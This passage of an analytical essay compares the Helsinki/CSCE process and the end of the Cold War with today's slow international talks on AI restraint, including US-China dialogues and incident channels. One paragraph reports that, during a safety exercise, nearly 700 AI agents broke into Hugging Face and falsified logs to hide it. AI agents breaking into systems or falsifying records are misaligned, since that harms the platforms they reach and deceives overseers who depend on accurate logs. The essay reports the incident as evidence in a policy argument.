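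Yugoslavia had taken part in the CSCE from the beginning and hosted its first follow-up meeting. In June 1991 the CSCE foreign ministers created a procedure for emergency meetings and declared their support for Yugoslav unity. Slovenia and Croatia declared independence a few days later, and the wars that followed killed more than 100,000 people. Yugoslavia's leaders could not agree on new frontiers, and the CSCE had no troops to keep the two sides of each conflict apart. The case counts against any general claim that years of Helsinki commitments make violence unlikely when a state breaks up, although it is not evidence about Soviet policy.

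### Did Helsinki language change any decisions?

Leaders often quoted the Final Act to support what they already wanted to do. Bush cited it for Germany, where free choice would bring the NATO membership he wanted, but was much more cautious about Lithuania, where it would harm Gorbachev. In a conversation published by the National Security Archive, Bush told Gorbachev that his own critics were accusing him of abandoning self-determination. This selective use of the Final Act gives some support to Sempa's view that geopolitics decided the outcome.

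But a justification can matter even if it isn't the motive. A leader who makes a concession has to defend it against colleagues who call it surrender. That is easier if he can point to a rule that his own country accepted years earlier and that also binds the other side. Gorbachev needed this kind of help. He had told Baker that German membership in NATO would make him look like a big loser and would be "the end of perestroika".

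The Final Act was unusually well suited to the purpose because it says that every state may join or refuse an alliance, and Brezhnev had signed it. The United Nations Charter recognises collective self-defence but does not state that right. The Final Act's frontier clause added less, because international law already allowed states to unite by consent.

Akhromeyev and Falin's anger shows that the principle did not persuade every influential Soviet official. I think the principle probably made the German concession somewhat easier to defend, but there is little evidence that it changed Gorbachev's decision.

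### If there had been no CSCE

Suppose the CSCE had never existed, but the Soviet economy had declined as it did and Gorbachev had come to power with the same outlook.

| Outcome | What would probably change | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet non-intervention in 1989 | Little, because Gorbachev and his advisers had other reasons | High |
| Loss of power by the Polish and Hungarian communists | Little, though their opponents would have had less help from abroad | Fairly high |
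| Collapse of East Germany | Fewer people would have applied to leave, and the Stasi would have arrested more of them; the Wall might have opened later and less peacefully | Low |
| German unification within NATO | Still likely, after harder bargaining and perhaps at a higher price | Moderate |
| Violence in Romania, the Baltic republics and Yugoslavia | Little | Fairly high |
| European institutions after 1990 | No existing forum would have included both superpowers and nearly all of Europe, so governments would have had to create one quickly or do without | High |

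The weakest part of this exercise is the assumption that Gorbachev would have stayed in power. Savranskaya can imagine Moscow using force in Eastern Europe only if hard-liners had staged a coup well before the one that failed in August 1991. If the CSCE made Gorbachev's retreat look less like a defeat, it may have reduced the risk of an earlier coup, and so prevented far more violence than any of its rules did directly. There is little evidence for this, however. The men who finally tried to overthrow him acted almost two years after the Berlin Wall opened, and they did so to stop a treaty that would have given the Soviet republics more power.

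## What can slow negotiating forums achieve for restraint in AI?

The CSCE was a slow-payoff forum, a recurring negotiation whose main benefits came years after its first agreements. Governments now hold recurring talks on artificial intelligence. Some people hope these will lead to AI restraint, meaning limits that states or companies deliberately accept on the pace, scale or uses of advanced AI development. But the technology may change radically before the talks produce any limits.

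### Two very different speeds

| CSCE milestone | Date | Time since the first talks | Time since the Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final Act signed | August 1975 | 2 years 8 months | – |
| Moscow Helsinki Group founded | May 1976 | 3 years 6 months | 9 months |
| Mandatory inspection agreed | September 1986 | 13 years 10 months | 11 years 2 months |
| First inspection | August 1987 | 14 years 9 months | 12 years |
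| Vienna document | January 1989 | 16 years 2 months | 13 years 5 months |
| Berlin Wall opens | November 1989 | 17 years | 14 years 3 months |

Drafting accounts for only a small part of this time. The Final Act took two years and eight months, and the Stockholm conference took as long to agree on inspection. Much of the rest was spent waiting for a Soviet government that wanted what the texts allowed. Smaller groups can also work faster. The two German states and the four wartime allies agreed to negotiate together in February 1990 and signed their treaty that September.

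Even two years and eight months is a long time in AI. Negotiators who started in July 2023 and worked at the CSCE's drafting speed would have finished in March 2026. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) puts the figure at about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, the strongest public model in mid-2023. In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and got a result of at least 16 hours, or two working days.

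These figures are uncertain. METR calls readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and a correction in March cut its values for recent models by up to a fifth. Estimates of the growth rate also differ. METR's January figures imply that task length has doubled every 89 days since 2024, or every six and a half months over the whole period since 2019. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) gives a doubling time of about four months, but requires a higher success rate. Over another two years and eight months, task length would grow roughly 2,000-fold at METR's faster rate, 30-fold at its slower rate and 200-fold at the Institute's. People drafting an agreement today cannot know which of these to plan for.

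Other measures don't settle the question. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments that people can solve completely, the best AI score was about 0.5 per cent in March 2026. In September the ARC Prize Foundation recorded 62.7 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra under its standard conditions. But Epoch AI's broader index of capabilities has risen at a fairly steady rate since 2024.

Forecasts differ by decades. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a median expert date of 2050 for AI that outperforms all but the best professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that it arrives this century. The Decoder reported in May that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI system building its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 at roughly 60 per cent. A forum that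 started now and took fourteen years would finish in 2040, ten years before the experts' median date and twelve years after the date in Clark's forecast.

### What AI forums have produced so far

The British government held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. At Seoul six months later, sixteen companies promised to publish how they would manage severe risks and to hold back any model whose risks they could not reduce enough. The summits led to a regular scientific report on AI safety and encouraged governments to set up institutes that test models, but no summit has produced a binding limit. In Paris in February 2025, the American and British governments refused to sign even the closing statement, and the New Delhi summit a year later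 ended with another voluntary declaration.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence on civilian AI but does not recommend policy. The Dialogue's first two sessions were scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027, and each is meant to end in a summary by its co-chairs. The United States voted against the panel when the Assembly appointed it in February 2026. Under the CSCE's consensus rule, that objection would have blocked the panel. The UN could go ahead, but Washington can now say that a majority imposed the panel on it. No East European government could say that about Principle VII, because the CSCE adopted it by consensus.

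Talks between Washington and Beijing have been intermittent. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI and did not meet again under President Biden. Later that year Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons, but TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* notes that little further cooperation followed. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The first session took place in September as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it.

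Xi's state visit to Washington that month formalised the arrangement. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The two governments use different names for the dialogue. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House on a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council on an "AI Dialogue". The White House said that both leaders had agreed on the American term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry, which said only that it "respects the US side's wording".

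The difference in terms could matter later, because a government could exploit it to avoid reporting an embarrassing accident. Researchers usually keep "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, but the Trump administration uses it for AI in general. The two sides have also not agreed on which meeting was the first. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that American officials described the November talks as the first.

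Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they still have to decide which operations count as major. The Final Act was at least a published text, whereas an engineer or legislator who wants to hold either president to the Shenzhen understanding can quote only an interview with Bessent.

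The governments then set the next session of the dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Bessent has suggested that future talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese magazine Caixin, proposes discussing what developers must do before they release a system. Discussing such requirements would bring the dialogue closer to restraint than an incident channel does, because a warning about an accident comes after someone has built and run the model.

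### What each explanation of 1989 implies

Historians of the CSCE were not writing about AI, so the implications that follow are inferences from their accounts.

Thomas's account depends on people inside a country who can quote their government's promises back to it. American employees, journalists and legislators could do this with an AI agreement. Chinese citizens would run far greater risks in doing so, so the same text might constrain Washington more than Beijing. In the 1970s the West had the advantage, because the human-rights passages required much more of Moscow than of Western governments. An American administration would have reason to resist an AI agreement that constrained the United States more than China.

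American critics also have little to quote at present, because their government has not promised any other country that it will restrain AI development. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that humanity could lose control of superintelligence. Representative Yassamin Ansari, who had no such promise to cite, reposted the essay and called on Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency", according to VOA.

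If economic decline drove the Soviet retreat, governments will accept limits on AI once unrestrained development does them more harm than they can bear, whether or not a forum exists. Neither the US nor the Chinese government seems close to that point. Trump said after the Shenzhen meeting that he was open to reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value" (quoted in Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). Accidents could change their minds. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. An incident channel might help each government learn from the other's accidents. But knowing about the harm may not be enough, since Soviet leaders knew about their economic decline for years before they cut back.

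On a leader-centred account of the Cold War's end, a forum is useful because it has proposals ready when someone powerful changes his mind. NATO had presented its inspection proposals in Stockholm more than two years before Gorbachev accepted them. In AI, two presidents and the heads of a few companies could change policy quickly, and Trump's position is not fixed. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, he told a reporter that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he also told the other leaders at the summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle the technology.

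A prepared text would help a president who settled on the first of those views, but it would help less if his successor disagreed. Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Trump has two years left in office.

The pressure account implies that talks produce limits only when each side has something the other badly wants. NATO had missiles to give up in exchange for the Soviet ones. Washington's clearest leverage over Chinese AI is its control of advanced chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened those controls, including on chips that Chinese organisations rent in foreign data centres. But Bessent did not offer to relax them in return for Chinese restraint. He said American laboratories had to keep their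 lead, and China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it was allowed to buy because it was building its own. If Chinese manufacturers succeed, the leverage will shrink, as Carter's grain embargo lost its force once Moscow could buy from Argentina.

There is also disagreement about whether to link the subjects at all. TAG24 reports that Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggested in May that keeping chip exports in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere. He may be right, but the West obtained its human-rights texts at Madrid and Vienna by refusing to separate them from the military talks Moscow wanted.

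### What is possible in months, in years and only later

Governments can set up contacts and a communication line within months. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American and Soviet negotiators signed a memorandum on 20 June 1963 that specified the cable route and equipment for a direct teletype link. The link was working by 30 August. The September 2026 announcements about the AI channel were much vaguer. Almost eight weeks later, public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

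Deciding what to send through the channel is harder than installing it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and appoint technical staff to handle the messages. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to concentrate on incidents that injure people or do serious economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing it to close. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks. The country whose hospital closed might not be able to tell which had happened, so an early message that the attack was unintended could prevent retaliation, if that country believed it.

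Some other modest measures could also start quickly. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, report on a workshop that OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, organised. Besides hotlines and incident sharing, the participants proposed several ways to make AI development easier for outsiders to interpret:

- published documents that describe a model's abilities and risks
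- labels or hidden marks that identify AI-generated content
- joint exercises in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, or rehearse a crisis around a table
- shared datasets and tests

Such measures are usually voluntary, can start small and are easy to change as the technology develops. According to the proceedings, they are also easy to discard. This weakness comes with starting quickly, and the 1975 rules on military exercises shared it.

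Reliable notification takes years because it has to become a habit. Moscow gave only the vaguest notice of the Zapad-81 exercise, six years after the Final Act, and compliance became good only in 1987. Large exercises took place every year, so governments got regular practice. Serious AI incidents are irregular, and a government will learn whether its counterpart reports honestly only when reporting is embarrassing. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before such an incident. Inspection takes longer still. Inspectors already knew how to count tanks, yet the CSCE's first inspection took place twelve years after the Final Act.

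Changes in what governments want come last, if at all. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has shown a change of mind about AI comparable to Gorbachev's about the danger of invasion. "Whoever wins SI wins," Trump told reporters the day after the Shenzhen meeting, according to Frudd. A government that believes this has little reason to limit its own most capable systems, however good its communications are. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of September may be close to the most the current relationship allows. He still sees the dialogue as a way for each side to understand the risks better. That understanding might eventually change what the two governments want, though nobody can say when.

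### Where the comparison breaks down

CSCE governments made promises about armies they commanded, but private companies develop most advanced AI, so a president who promises to report accidents may not know that one has happened. This is why Triolo puts domestic reporting rules first. One advantage of private development is that companies can accept limits without waiting for a treaty, as sixteen did in Seoul. Shoker and colleagues expect many confidence-building measures to involve companies directly. But a company that holds back alone may lose customers to competitors that don't, much as a state that disarms alone may lose security.

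AI capabilities also change in ways that can make negotiated limits obsolete. A tank division in 1986 was much like one in 1975, so the delegates in Stockholm could argue for years about thresholds that would still be relevant when they finished. Shoker and colleagues point out that developers often discover what a model can do only by testing it after training. An agreement that names particular abilities could therefore miss the ones that turn out to matter. This problem would arise much more often in AI than it did with the Stockholm rules, whose troop thresholds would not have covered Able Archer, a command exercise that alarmed Soviet officials without putting large forces in the field.

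A large military exercise is hard to hide from satellites. Satellites can also see a data centre, but not whether its chips are training a new model or serving existing customers. An inspector inside could find out more but would probably also see valuable trade secrets, whereas a visiting officer who counted tanks learned little about how to build one. Shoker and colleagues observe that states are reluctant to join security agreements that reveal too much about their capabilities. As a partial solution, they suggest that governments could share research on making models safer while protecting research on making them more capable, since the two are to some extent separate. This would help with accidents, but neither government could use it to check whether the other was keeping to a limit on capability.

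The most serious difference is in what the two sides wanted. Moscow came to Helsinki to have its post-war frontiers confirmed, and the West could readily agree because it had no intention of moving them. According to the editorial that opens the collection by Scherbakowa and colleagues, calls to revive the "spirit of Helsinki" often overlook how far the Soviet Union was a status quo power in Europe. China is not a status quo power in AI. McGuire observes that it is behind the United States but close enough to think it can catch up. A limit that froze the present ranking would suit Washington, which wants to stay ahead, but would be much harder for Beijing to accept.

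China may still want things a forum could provide. Yeni Şafak reports that the Chinese foreign ministry would like the United Nations to have a central role in AI governance, and a dialogue between equals gives China some of the recognition that East Germany sought from the CSCE. But East Germany signed the Helsinki Final Act to gain that recognition, then resisted the demands of later meetings.

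The bilateral channel also lacks neutral members to mediate, which the CSCE had. The AI summits and the UN include neutral countries, but those forums have less influence over the American and Chinese governments than those governments have over each other.

### Do slow talks delay urgent limits?

The best argument for starting a slow forum now is that nobody can predict when it will be needed. The mandate for the Stockholm conference dates from one of the worst months for East-West relations in the early 1980s, yet it led to the text that Gorbachev accepted three years later. The burden of holding talks is also small compared with the damage from a crisis that two governments misread. If the experts who expect the most capable AI systems around 2050 are right, even a very slow process has time to mature.

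One objection is that these benefits may arrive after the decisions that matter. Ansari wants Congress to act on AI immediately and says that it "can't wait until 2027". Politicians can point to a dialogue when people ask what they are doing, and companies could cite it as a reason to oppose national laws until an international agreement is ready. A dialogue can also reassure people who ought to be worried. The Soviet General Staff planned to announce Soyuz-80 under the Final Act while preparing a possible intervention in Poland. Similarly, a government could report minor AI accidents punctually while keeping quiet about its most dangerous project.

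The CSCE's early record gives some support to the objection that such forums work too slowly. The Final Act alone did not keep most Soviet dissidents out of prison between 1977 and 1985. If AI could cause comparable harm within a few years, a forum that might produce results in the late 2030s would be too late to prevent it.

Supporters of slow forums can reply that governments do not have to choose between them and faster negotiations or domestic action. The superpowers negotiated the INF Treaty bilaterally and signed it in December 1987, while the Vienna delegations were still arguing. The talks on German unification finished in seven months because few governments took part and events forced them to hurry. The CSCE did not delay either agreement, and it supplied one of the principles that Bush used in the talks on unification. In AI, governments could regulate companies at home or conclude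 a narrow agreement with one rival while broader talks continued.

This works only if the urgent negotiation does not have to wait for the slow one. At Vienna, Western governments got better human-rights commitments by delaying the talks on conventional forces, which did not open until March 1989. Governments that tie an urgent AI limit to a wider bargain would also have to choose between a faster agreement and more leverage.
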